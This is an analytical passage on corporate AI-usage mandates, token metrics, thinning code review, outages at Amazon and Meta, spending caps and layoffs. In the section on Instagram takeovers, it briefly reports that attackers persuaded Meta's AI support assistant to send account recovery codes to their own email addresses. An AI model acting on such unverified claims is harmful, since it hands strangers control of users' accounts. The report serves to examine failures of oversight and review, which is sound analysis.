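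Many of the additional apps may be poor, or they may be decent apps that nobody can find, since people's attention doesn't grow when the number of apps doubles. Demirer and colleagues can't tell which. Their data exclude software that companies build for their own use or sell to other businesses. Business customers pay for a product over years and often ask for specific features, so extra work on that product might be more likely to be used than another phone app. To check this at He and colleagues' company, someone would have to link the additional PRs to features that customers requested and then used.

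## Where people drop out of writing, review and staffing

The mandate at the company He and colleagues studied concerned merged pull requests. As output doubled, the share of changes that people reviewed fell, though no executive had told reviewers to stop reading. A target can also indirectly reduce how much code people write or how many people a company employs. Each of these effects depends on a series of steps, and the evidence for some of those steps is thin.

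### Writing: when typing by hand lowers the score

A developer who types the postcode fix by hand adds nothing to her token count and lowers the AI share of her code. If she believes that someone will act on either number, she has a reason to give the fix to an agent. She then writes less code by hand than she would have chosen to.

The Microsoft engineer who admitted to padding told Orosz that internal dashboards track tokens as well as the percentages of code written by AI and by hand.

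Engineers at Meta had particular reason to worry about such numbers in the spring of 2026. On 20 April, Reuters reported that the company planned to lay off 10% of its staff a month later, and Meta confirmed it. After the layoff news, engineers learned that managers would inspect token counts in performance reviews, Gergely Orosz reported in his newsletter in June. He thought an engineer could now lose their job for writing code by hand, but not for causing an outage through poor review. He names nobody who lost a job for writing code by hand, and Meta had told Business Insider that it rewards results and not use alone. Still, engineers with four weeks to wait for a layoff list would probably not want to risk having low token counts.

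It is much harder to know what these developers would have done without the metric. Suppose a developer would choose to give agents 70 of every 100 tasks, but her department requires 80. The quota makes her hand over ten more tasks. Once agents improve enough that she would choose to give them 85, the quota changes nothing. Unless managers keep raising the quota, it therefore removes less human work as the tools improve.

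The Microsoft engineer delegated work to raise the count, but that is one person. We don't know how many tasks developers in general delegate for that reason, so we can't say whether an 80% quota results in ten tasks in a hundred moving from people to AI, or none.

### Review: when approving counts and reading doesn't

When a company rewards merged changes and agents make them easy to produce, the number of changes to review grows faster than the number of people who can check them. Careful reading takes reviewers away from work that counts toward their own targets, so they approve more changes without reading them. If the queue still grows, managers may let software approve changes.

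Counting code reviews wouldn't necessarily encourage careful reviewing, because an engineer gets a higher count by approving twenty changes unread than by reading two closely. Orosz lists the number of reviews among the figures that managers at Meta have used when arguing over their engineers' ratings.

Reviewers may also have less time to concentrate. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, cites an ActivTrak analysis of 164,000 workers, which found that time spent on email, messaging and chat more than doubled after people adopted AI tools. Time for focused, uninterrupted work fell by 9%. The analysis wasn't specific to developers, and people may adopt AI just as they are getting busier.

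A company with a long review queue can let changes wait, limit how many each developer opens, or move people into review. Letting people approve unread code instead is a choice by managers, and they could make it because the AI reviewer is good. That may be why He and colleagues' company allowed automatic approval, or it may just have wanted to clear the backlog.

Review at Meta seems to have thinned even further. Orosz's sources told him that in April and May it was very common, across the codebase, for AI-generated changes to go in with another AI's review and no human input. But Meta was also moving 30 to 50% of the engineers on core teams into a group that produces training data for its AI models, and then carried out the layoffs. If a ten-person team loses four members, each of the remaining six has two thirds more to review, even if the amount of code stays the same. That pressure came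 from staffing decisions, so usage metrics were not the only cause of the thinner review.

### Amazon's outages

Amazon is the best-documented and most disputed case of outages that people have linked to AI at a company with a usage target. In December 2025, its cloud division, AWS, had an outage in Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers their spending. The Financial Times blamed AI. Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and that it could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It said the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions.

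These accounts are partly compatible, since a person can make an error by giving an agent too much access and the agent can then do the damage. Amazon later added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live production systems.

In March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week. In one of them, shoppers couldn't check out or see prices for about six hours. According to Roytburg, the Financial Times saw two versions of a document that staff had prepared for a meeting about the incidents. The earlier version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025, but someone deleted that reference before the meeting.

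Amazon answered that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon calls the cause "unrelated to AI" and blames its systems for letting a user's error spread too far. But by Amazon's own description, the tool's advice contributed to the incident, even though the wiki was already outdated and the engineer chose to act on the advice.

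Amazon has confirmed one incident in which bad advice from AI played a part, and it denies that AI-written code caused any. The deleted line suggests that someone inside the company suspected a wider pattern, but it appeared only in a draft and may have been deleted because it was wrong. Amazon also says the Financial Times corrected some of its first claims. In the confirmed incident, an engineer took the action, so it isn't a clear case of a missing reviewer. At most, the engineer relied on an AI tool for knowledge that a colleague might once have supplied.

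### The sign-off rule that Amazon denies

Accounts conflict on whether Amazon then tightened approval of AI-assisted changes. According to the Financial Times' report, *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president who later criticized the Kirorank leaderboard, wrote in a briefing note that someone more senior must approve any change a junior or mid-level engineer makes with AI's help. Amazon replied that it has no such requirement, according to *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026), and in its own statement it called reports of new approval rules false.

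There is more agreement that Amazon wanted some kind of added caution. According to Roytburg, CNBC obtained internal documents in which Treadwell acknowledged that safeguards for generative AI weren't fully established and promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the retail site. Amazon says it updated its internal guidance. Treadwell may have proposed a sign-off rule that never took effect, or he may have described a practice some teams already followed.

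If the rule was real, pressure from management can add human work to software development as well as remove it. Amazon was still pushing for more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week, so it would have been ordering engineers to write less code by hand and senior engineers to check more.

The peer review introduced after the December incident requires the very people Amazon has been laying off, according to Last Week in AWS, a newsletter about Amazon's cloud business. Amazon cut roughly 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026. Roytburg says the October cuts mostly affected middle managers, who may not have been reviewing much code. Some Amazon engineers told the Financial Times that job cuts had left them with more incidents to handle, which Amazon disputes.

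Lukasz Olejnik, a cybersecurity consultant, told Rogelberg that faster coding can disrupt the systems for checking and releasing code. He expects every company to use AI and doesn't oppose that, but he objects to "speed for its own sake", which fairly describes a target that counts only use or output.

### Meta and the Instagram takeovers

In April 2026 a Meta developer told Orosz that careless AI-generated code seemed to have caused some serious incidents there. The developer suspected that a colleague behind one of them had cared more about producing huge amounts of code than about the product. The developer based this on how the code looked, and Orosz doesn't identify the incidents.

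Around 30 May, attackers took over Instagram accounts, including that of the Obama White House. They told Meta's AI support assistant that an account had been hacked and got it to send the recovery code to their own email address. Apparently nothing checked whether the owner had ever used that address. Orosz calls the incident the most embarrassing outage in Meta's history.

Insiders told him that AI-generated, AI-reviewed code was partly to blame, as was the weakening of the security teams. Instagram's trust and safety team had lost about half its staff to data work and layoffs. But he wrote only that the change that let the attackers in "looked like" one that no person had reviewed. Meta had published no explanation when he wrote, about two weeks later.

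A careful human reviewer might well have asked why the code never checked the address, but people have long shipped equally basic faults. A fully staffed team might also have noticed the takeovers before users complained. To settle the cause, Meta would have to disclose who or what wrote and approved the change, and whether anyone opened it first. Until then, AI-only review is a plausible but unconfirmed cause, and the link between that kind of review and token counts is weaker still.

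### The case for automated review

People who favor automated review can reply that human review was never as thorough as it looked. At the company in He and colleagues' study, reviewers approved about half of all changes without comment even before the order. An AI reviewer at least processes every change it receives. AI review should therefore be compared with the mix of close reading and quick approval that a company actually had, and it could improve on that mix even if it were worse than review by a careful colleague.

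Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 of every 100 changes contain a serious fault. People read 40 of the 100 closely, find 60% of the faults in those, and find none in the rest. An AI reviewer finds 40% of the faults in all 100.

| Who reviews | Changes | Serious faults | Faults that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| People read 40 closely | 100 | 10 | 7.6 |
| AI reviews all, nobody reads | 100 | 10 | 6.0 |
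| AI reviews all, people also read 40 | 100 | 10 | 4.6 |
| AI reviews all, nobody reads | 300 | 30 | 18.0 |
| AI reviews all, people also read 40 | 300 | 30 | 16.6 |

For the same 100 changes, the AI reviewer alone lets fewer faults through than people alone, because it also checks the 60 changes that nobody had read. It would do so at any detection rate above 24%. Using both lets through fewer still. But if agents triple the number of changes, more than twice as many faults reach customers as before, even with both kinds of review, so a company could truthfully report that its review had improved while its customers saw more failures.

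The rows with both kinds of review assume that the AI reviewer is as likely to catch a fault that a person would miss as one that a person would catch. In practice some faults are hard for everyone to find, so the combination would probably catch slightly fewer faults than those rows show. If the AI reviewer runs on the same model as the agent that wrote the code, it may also have the same blind spots, and its detection rate would be lowest for the changes that people no longer read.

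A company could measure most of this. It could plant known faults in a sample of changes in a test setting and count how many each kind of reviewer catches. It could also randomly assign similar changes to AI review alone or to AI review plus a person, then compare serious incidents over the following year. The revert rate isn't enough, for the same reasons it is limited at He and colleagues' company.

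Review is also meant to ensure that more than one person understands the code, and fault counts don't measure that. A company can test for it by timing how long a developer who didn't write a change takes to repair it when it breaks. If repairs take longer where AI did the reviewing, some of the time saved on approvals is being lost later.

The most sensible argument for automated review is that it can handle routine changes, giving people time for dangerous ones, such as changes to account recovery. Accepting this argument would require evidence that people read the dangerous changes more closely than before. At He and colleagues' company, the typical reviewer commented on no more changes per month after automation than before, though the records don't show whether those were the most important ones.

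### Staffing: when a person needs a justification

A manager who wants another developer normally has to argue that there is enough work. Under a headcount rule like Lütke's, she must also show that AI can't do that work. This is hard to show when the tools improve every few months, so a cautious manager may not ask for the hire. Nobody has to show that a person couldn't do the work before giving it to an agent, and a company that doesn't cap token spending doesn't even require a budget request.

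Such a rule can shrink a team if it covers replacements for people who leave, but not if it covers only extra posts. Suppose a company applies it to every vacancy, 10% of developers leave each year, and managers can justify replacing half of them. A department of 100 would have about 86 people after three years, without any layoffs.

The hardest claim to verify is that the rule stopped a hire the budget would have allowed, because requests that managers never make leave no record. A company that wants to save money would approve fewer posts with or without AI, and a headcount rule lets it give a more flattering reason than saving money.

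Shopify's workforce was already shrinking before Lütke wrote his memo. Its annual reports give about 11,600 employees at the end of 2022, 8,300 a year later and 8,100 at the end of 2024. Most of that fall came from layoffs and the sale of the logistics business in 2023. The memo's rule may have contributed to any decline since then. Thawar, Shopify's head of engineering, also said in 2025 that the company would take on about 1,000 interns that year. Interns are cheap and temporary, which makes them easier to justify than permanent staff, but a company that expected AI to do all its junior work would be unlikely to hire that many.

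The language-learning company Duolingo announced a similar rule in April 2025. Its chief executive, Luis von Ahn, wrote that teams would get new staff only if they couldn't automate more of their work, and that the company would gradually stop using contractors for work AI could do. After public criticism, he wrote in May that Duolingo was hiring at the same speed as before, and he said in August that it had never laid off a full-time employee. He had an obvious interest in reassuring people, but if he was right, the rule had little immediate effect on permanent jobs. Contractors were more exposed, but Duolingo had already cut about 10% of them around the end of 2023.

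### Coinbase's layoffs in May 2026

Coinbase cut 14% of its staff, just under 700 people, in May 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Coinbase didn't just lay off 14% of its staff due to AI*, reports that Brian Armstrong gave several reasons. The main one was to flatten the company to no more than five layers below him. He also cited a downturn in cryptocurrency, from which Coinbase earns its money. He said that engineers using AI now ship in days what used to take a team weeks, and that this had influenced the decision.

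The 2026 layoffs had a different purpose from the dismissals that followed Armstrong's Saturday meeting. He was cutting jobs, and engineers could lose theirs however much they used AI. Coinbase's mandate may have contributed by getting engineers to work in ways that made smaller teams seem possible, but none of his stated reasons depends on anyone refusing to use AI.

Armstrong particularly wanted to replace "pure managers" with "player-coaches", who lead people and also do the work. Each leader would have 15 or more people reporting to them. If 15 developers each opened as many pull requests as developers at He and colleagues' company did in April 2026, they would open about 660 a month, or roughly 30 every working day. A player-coach with their own work to do could read only a small part of them. Coinbase also planned "AI-native pods", some with only one person, who directs agents and covers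 engineering, design and product management. No colleague would review that person's code unless another team did it.

It is unclear how much of the cut was due to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has warned of "AI washing", in which companies blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. Aleksandar Tomic, an associate dean at Boston College, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that investors punish companies that admit to business problems but reward those that lay people off for efficiency. Armstrong mentioned the business problem, which makes his account more believable than most. Even so, the falling crypto market would be enough to explain a cut of this size.

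Executives' explanations can also change within months. In June 2025 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote that the company would need fewer employees because AI would make it more efficient. When Amazon laid off staff in October, he told investors that the layoffs were about culture, while another Amazon memo on the same layoffs cited the need to adapt to "transformative technology". In February 2026 the payments company Block cut about 4,000 people, nearly half its staff, and directly credited AI. An announcement on the day of the layoffs can't establish whether Block was right, because that depends on how the remaining staff coped afterwards.

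### Would people step back without orders?

People may be dropping out of this work because agents have become good enough. Hardly any developers read the machine code their compilers produce. They stopped because they rarely found problems in it, and no manager had to forbid it. On this account, developers are now giving up reading source code for the same reason, and the targets and headcount rules are mostly a way for executives to take credit.

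The AI companies' own history fits this well. Anthropic describes staff copying short snippets from chatbots into text editors until 2025, then using agents that could write whole files, and now agents that run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. Each change followed an improvement in the tools. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for the evaluation group METR that the abilities AI needs for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). That month Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads Google DeepMind, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

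Better agents also explain why output at the company in He and colleagues' study rose most steeply well after the mandate, but not why an engineer would use an agent for a job it does worse.

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026). The lab has some of the best tools in the world, so this figure helps show how far the capability explanation can go. Google had said in April that AI wrote 75% of its new code. The two figures are compatible because a developer can direct an agent closely without typing any of the code.

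The 88% figure is good evidence that agents couldn't yet replace developers at Google DeepMind, and it is a reason to doubt claims that a team elsewhere needs almost nobody. It is much weaker evidence about whether developers review agents' work, because a developer who tells an agent to try again has steered it even if they never read the result. The figure also doesn't show whether people were absent from the other 12% because the agent did well or because they were busy.

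AI doesn't take over every task it can do. Roytburg cites research by Anthropic from early 2026 which found that AI could in theory handle 94% of tasks in software and mathematics but was automating only about 33%. Anthropic attributed the gap to legal constraints and institutional problems, among other things. Factors other than capability therefore affect how much of the gap closes, and an order from the chief executive could be one of them. The figures are old for this field, though, and the 94% is an estimate of what AI might do, not a test result.

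The two explanations do predict different things in each kind of work.

| Work | If orders and targets are the cause | If better agents are the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Developers return to typing small fixes when the company stops counting | Developers keep delegating them |
| Review | Unread approvals rise near deadlines, for risky and routine code alike | People stop reading routine code first and keep reading risky code |
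| Staffing | Hiring falls when a headcount rule starts, even in teams where agents do badly | Hiring falls first in teams whose agents need the least help |

Attributing staffing cuts to AI also requires ruling out financial causes. If Coinbase hires again when cryptocurrency recovers, even though its agents have improved further by then, the downturn will look like the main cause of the cut. Armstrong's explanation will look stronger if the company's revenue recovers and the jobs don't come back.

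A company could test whether counting merged pull requests makes people review less code themselves. It would give all its teams the same agents and the same AI reviewer, but count merged pull requests in only half of the teams, chosen at random. If people's reading of code falls equally in both halves, the target isn't the reason. If it falls mainly in the counted teams, better agents can't be the whole explanation, because both halves have them. The company would need to keep the teams' code fairly separate, since a reviewer on an uncounted team who checks a counted team's work would take on its backlog.

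## Spending caps, new review criteria and legal limits

Several companies that had pushed staff to use AI changed their incentives during 2026. Some limited how much each employee could spend on it, and others told managers to stop judging people by their token counts. Developers' use of agents kept rising afterwards at Uber and Meta. This suggests that the old incentives were not the main reason for it, although both companies continued to monitor use.

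### Caps at Uber and Meta

Uber had encouraged staff to use as much AI as they could and ranked them on leaderboards, according to *四个月烧光全年AI预算，为啥连Uber也烧不起token了？* (江瀚视野, 2026). In April 2026, its chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, revealed that Uber had already spent its AI budget for the year. Rogelberg (2026), in *Cognition CEO says tech companies got ‘carried away’ with token leaderboards*, reports that the budget ran out in four months, while Mills (2026), in *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps*, reports that it ran out in the first quarter. Uber hasn't published the amount. Willison (2026) didn't find the overspending surprising, because Uber would have set the budget in 2025, before anyone could have predicted how popular coding agents would become.

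Uber then limited every employee to $1,500 a month on each agentic coding tool, as Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026) reported on 2 June. The limits are separate, so someone who reaches the Claude Code limit can still use Cursor. Employees can track their spending on a dashboard and ask for an exception.

Uber's cap is generous. The company that He and colleagues studied had no limit, and it spent an average of $856 per developer on Claude Code in April 2026. Willison calculates that an Uber engineer with two tools could spend $36,000 a year, about 11% of the median pay package for Uber's US engineers.

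Red Hat, which makes business software, has a much tighter limit of $300 a month for each developer, and developers can't pass on what they don't use, according to a report in The Register cited by Cornelißen (2026) in *Meta streicht den Tokenzähler aus der Bewertung*. Red Hat has not commented. AT&T and Walmart had also begun to restrict employees' use of AI tools by June, according to Constantin (2026) in *Tokenminimizing*.

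After introducing the cap, Uber worked on making agents cheaper to run. One of its engineers, Uday Kiran Medisetty, breaks the bill into six parts, which Port's *Inside the Software Factory* sets out:

total spend = users × sessions per user × turns per session × requests per turn × tokens per request × price per token

A turn is one instruction from the engineer and everything the agent does in response, which may take many requests to the model. Uber wants the first two terms to grow because they measure adoption. It tries to shrink the next three, which measure how much the agent does on its own, and looks for lower prices.

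According to Mills, Uber sends small tasks to cheaper models, limits an interactive session to 400,000 tokens, and shows engineers the running cost as they work. It also caches text the model has already processed for an hour instead of five minutes, because engineers often leave a session idle for more than five minutes.

Agents received 9.4 times as many weekly requests in August as in February, while total spending had been stable since April. For the same model, the cost of 1,000 requests fell nearly 34% from its peak. At constant spending, that drop would pay for only about 50% more requests, so most of the growth came either before April or from moving work to cheaper models.

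Uber's engineers therefore used agents much more while the company was trying to limit its AI spending. This is hard to explain if they had been using them mainly to look busy. But Uber still wanted adoption to grow, and heavy use doesn't show that customers benefited. Uber's president, Andrew Macdonald, said earlier in the year that the link between AI spending and successful features wasn't there yet, according to *Uber’s tech chief says the AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ era is ending* (Stanciuc, 2026).

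Meta announced its own limits in June, in a memo to about 6,000 employees. 机器之心's *员工骂高管、限token使用量、扎克伯格承认犯错* (2026) relays The Information's account of the memo. Meta expected internal AI use to cost billions of dollars in 2026. It was building a platform to track employees' use and spending in real time, set budgets, cap token spending and send automatic alerts about sudden jumps. It planned to manage tokens through formal budgets and allocations by 2027. Limited supply may also have been a reason, as Gizmodo mentions a Financial Times report from the same month that Google was restricting Meta's supply of tokens.

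Cornelißen adds that Meta's staff used 73.7 trillion tokens in a little over 30 days. That is about a fifth more than the total on the Claudeonomics leaderboard, which closed in April. The two counts may not cover exactly the same people and tools, and Meta still had its official dashboard. Even so, closing the leaderboard doesn't seem to have reduced use much, if at all.

### A cap on top of a target

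An employee's best response to a cap depends on what else her company measures. With only a leaderboard of token use, she loses nothing by using extra tokens and may improve her rank, so she might as well leave an agent running. Under a monthly cap that she might reach, wasting tokens early in the month leaves her fewer for later. If the company also expects everyone to use AI each week, she can meet that expectation with one short question and save the rest of her allowance for real work.

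A target for the share of code written by AI is much harder to combine with a cap. Suppose a developer has $200 left under the cap this month, enough for an agent to do one of two jobs.

| Job for the agent | Cost | Lines of AI code | Time it saves her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write routine tests | $200 | 4,000 | 4 hours |
| Trace an intermittent fault at the checkout | $200 | 20 | 10 hours |

A spending cap discourages padding, but it can also make a developer choose between meeting her target for AI code and making the best use of the tool. If her cap covers only one of two jobs, tracing a fault or writing tests, she saves six hours more by having the agent trace the fault. But if she is below her target, she should give the agent the tests and look for the fault herself. Without the cap, she would have given the agent both jobs, and the target would have done no harm.

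A tight monthly cap could lead developers to write some code by hand again, since anyone who uses up their allowance by the 20th has to work without an agent or ask for more. They would then be hand-writing whatever code was left at the end of the month, which isn't necessarily the code that most needs a person. And if managers base next year's allowance on this year's spending, as they often do with other budgets, staff will have a reason to use up what remains.

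### Meta's new review criteria

On 1 September 2026 two Meta executives, Maher Saba and Santosh Janardhan, sent engineers new performance guidance stating that Meta "will not use AI adoption dashboards or token counts to evaluate impact". Under the guidance, managers should look at the quality and speed of an engineer's work and the complexity and scope of the problems they take on. The executives also removed instructions to use AI for particular tasks and references to particular AI tools.

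WIRED then spoke to three employees and reported on Meta's new guidance for performance reviews. According to Cornelißen's summary, Meta dropped "usage of AI" as a criterion and the "AI Native" classification. The guidance now allows for results that "can be supported by AI or other means", which would protect an engineer who does good work without AI.

Meta called this a clarification. Spokesperson Tracy Clayton told WIRED that the company had always judged people by their contributions and had never used labels such as "AI Native" in performance reviews. The claim about labels may be literally true, since a phrase can appear in written guidance without any manager using it to decide a rating.

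It is harder to believe that AI use itself never counted. Meta had announced "AI-driven impact" as a core expectation for 2026, and 龙 reports that its performance system tracked token use and AI-assisted coding among hundreds of other metrics. Gizmodo also cites journalist Kevin Roose's report that Meta was rewarding heavy users of AI and "chastening" others. None of this shows how much token counts affected anyone's rating, but engineers had good reason to think they might.

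Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, had already written to staff that nobody should use AI tools just for the sake of it. 龙 dates his memo to April, while Cornelißen dates it to June. If April is correct, engineers heard this months before the formal criteria changed and at about the time they were learning of the coming layoffs. They may reasonably have waited for the criteria to change before acting on the memo.

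While Meta was removing AI use from reviews, it was also encouraging staff to try Hatch, a new internal agent that works on its own in a browser and other applications, though trying it is voluntary. Employees told WIRED that Hatch uses many more tokens than the earlier chatbots and coding assistants, and that their own token use is still rising. They described the new review criteria as a small but welcome change because they feel less pressure to use AI where it doesn't help, but they assume management still wants to see that they can handle the tools.

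Rising token use after September is therefore weak evidence of why people use AI at Meta. A developer who gives Hatch the same jobs she used to give a chatbot will use more tokens without depending on AI any more. Comparing the number of tasks people delegated before and after the change would be more informative.

### Amazon's advice to engineers

Amazon's October guidance keeps more of the earlier pressure to use AI. The memo that Terkowitz published accompanies a new description of the software engineer's role. The drafters debated how much of that description should be about AI, and decided to base it on an engineer's effect on customers, the business and the team. They argue that any definition of good AI practice would look outdated within a year and could hold back people who followed it.

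They also explain that making usage a target would raise costs through tokenmaxxing, and that rewarding lines of code makes software needlessly complicated.

But the memo tells engineers who don't yet use AI in their daily work to start as soon as possible. Tilo quotes another passage, which says that teams and individuals who aren't adopting AI or increasing their output metrics "are falling behind". The memo also says it is appropriate for engineers to use the metrics, with care, when thinking about their own careers. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) notes that Amazon is far from abandoning the metrics.

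Amazon engineers who write code by hand can now defend that choice if they document why AI doesn't help. This is a real improvement on a rule with no exceptions, but colleagues who use AI for the same work don't have to document a reason, so using AI is still easier. The memo does ask managers to check whether the heaviest users deliver more, which should discourage those users from inflating their usage.

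One defense of the metrics is that they correlate with useful output. But teams that deliver a lot may use many tokens because they have a lot to do, or because they work on new products, where agents help most. In either case, another team would not match their output just by using more tokens. By Goodhart's law, the correlation is also likely to weaken if engineers conclude that their careers depend on the metrics.

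### Targets that are nearly out of reach without AI

The cybersecurity company Mimecast includes AI in performance reviews but gives employees no credit for the time it saves them. In *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them* (Stoller, 2026), Tim Seamans, Mimecast's vice-president of AI acceleration, says the company rewards people for the value they create and for how they "rethink the work itself", not for how much they use AI. About half of the employees have set themselves AI goals, such as earning a certificate or learning to build a team of agents.

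Companies have sensible reasons not to reward time savings, which are easy to exaggerate and benefit the company only if people do something useful with the time. Rogelberg cites a Boston Consulting Group survey of nearly 12,000 frontline employees, in which 42% said regular AI use saved them about a day a week. But 66% had little or no guidance on what to do with the time, and half weren't spending it on other strategic projects.

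Mimecast still closely monitors individual AI use. AI agents send managers regular reports on each employee's use and "token efficiency", and identify "champions" to praise on team calls. An employee who doesn't adopt an "AI-native mindset" would tend to get a rating below expectations. Managers who get these reports every few weeks will find them hard to ignore in performance reviews, whatever the formal criteria are.

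The company also ties bonuses partly to company-wide results. Seamans said these targets don't require AI but are "almost unachievable" without rethinking the work around it. One employee has little effect on company-wide results, so the bonus probably puts less pressure on her than the reports do. Seamans's remark matters more for companies that set such targets for individual engineers. Amazon engineers described this situation in 2025 in TechSpot's *Amazon engineers say AI has turned coding into an assembly line*. They said using AI was technically optional, but they needed it to meet output goals that affected their reviews.

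An output target can amount to an AI mandate, depending on how high the company sets it. Suppose a developer can finish 20 tasks a month by hand and 28 with AI. A target of 18 lets her choose whether to use AI. A target of 25 forces her to use it, even if nobody tracks her token use. To reach a target of 40, she would have to use AI and also work longer or take less care. Executives at the company studied by He and colleagues asked for output to double, but the study's main estimate is that AI raised it by 46%.

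A uniform target is also harder to meet in some jobs than in others. In that study, AI brought a clear gain in new repositories and little or none in old ones. An engineer who maintains old code could use AI every day and still miss a target that her colleagues on a new product reach easily.

So a target of 25 is a mandate in practice, but it works differently from a usage quota. A developer can meet a usage quota with a useless tool, but that tool would make an output target harder to reach. If people take up AI to meet an output target, that is some evidence that it helps with whatever the company is counting. Pressure from management works under such a target only because the tool is useful, so it makes less sense to ask whether pressure or usefulness caused the change.

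Scott Wu, the head of Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, wants companies to rank engineers by output instead of token use. This would stop the most obvious waste. But companies usually measure output by a metric like merged pull requests, so engineers get no credit for careful review.

### Counting an individual's tokens in Germany

In Germany, an employer may need the works council's permission to count each employee's tokens. Under section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act, a works council, which employees elect to represent them, has a say over the introduction and use of technology "intended" to monitor their behavior or performance. The Federal Labor Court interprets "intended" very broadly. Cornelißen explains that the court confirmed, in a case about Microsoft's Office 365, that technology qualifies if it is objectively capable of collecting and recording such information,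 regardless of what the employer means to do with it.

Amazon's assurance that it counted tokens to understand costs would therefore not affect a German works council's rights. Those rights fairly clearly cover a dashboard that links AI use to named people, so the employer has to reach an agreement with the council before introducing one. If they can't agree, a conciliation board decides, so the council can't block a dashboard forever. The rule also doesn't protect employees at companies that have no elected council.

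A personal spending cap like Uber's raises the same problem as a leaderboard, because the company has to record what each person spends to enforce it. Cornelißen recommends counting by team or project, which is enough to manage a budget and notice unusual spending. A company can also measure performance from logs of each engineer's merged pull requests, so it still has to involve the works council if it switches from tracking tokens to tracking output.

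These rules limit monitoring much more than they limit mandates. In January 2024 the Hamburg labor court rejected a works council's request to stop an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT. The employees used private accounts in a web browser, and the employer couldn't see who was using the tool or when. That reasoning would not cover company accounts for Cursor or Claude Code, which log each developer's use.

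Data protection law applies whether or not there is a works council. A token count linked to a named employee is personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. The employer needs a legal basis for collecting it, must tell staff what it is for, and may not simply reuse it for an incompatible purpose. A company that collects spending figures to control costs and then uses them in a performance review could be breaking these rules.

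In the United States, Cornelißen reports, about two dozen people whom Meta laid off in May sued in July over the usage metrics. They argue that anyone absent because of illness or family duties couldn't build up usage and suffered for it. Meta denies this. Absence would have put people at a disadvantage if managers compared raw totals, because a person on leave for three months out of six will have about half the tokens of an equally active colleague. If the case produces evidence about how managers chose whom to lay off, that evidence could also help show whether Meta always judged people by their contributions, as it claims.

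### Whether people read more of the code

Less padding saves money but does little to reduce reviewers' work. The engineer at Microsoft had an agent build a prototype and then threw it away, so nobody had to review it. Uber's savings may even add to reviewers' work, because engineers can run many more agents for the same money. *Running a Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale* (Medisetty, 2026) reports that Uber attributes more than 70% of its pull requests to agents.

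Meta's criteria might help a little. A manager who has to judge the quality of an engineer's output has some reason to value careful review, but the same guidance also covers speed. Osmonbekov reports that Shopify's Tobi Lütke complained in September about "slop grenades", AI-generated emails and code that leave colleagues with more to review. It is good that a chief executive who made AI use a basic expectation has noticed this problem, but his complaint doesn't give reviewers more time.

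Amazon made the clearest attempt to restore human checks after its outages in March, though this was unrelated to its usage metrics. It reportedly lost 120,000 orders in one outage that month and 6.3 million in another. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes a three-month period in which engineers on affected systems had to get additional approvals, document their changes and comply with automated reliability checks.

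Amazon has called reports of new approval rules, including the senior sign-off rule, false, so it is unclear how much extra review took place. Even as reported, the 90-day period covered only critical changes. If it began in March and ended on schedule, it was over by the end of June, four months before Amazon published its new guidance for engineers.
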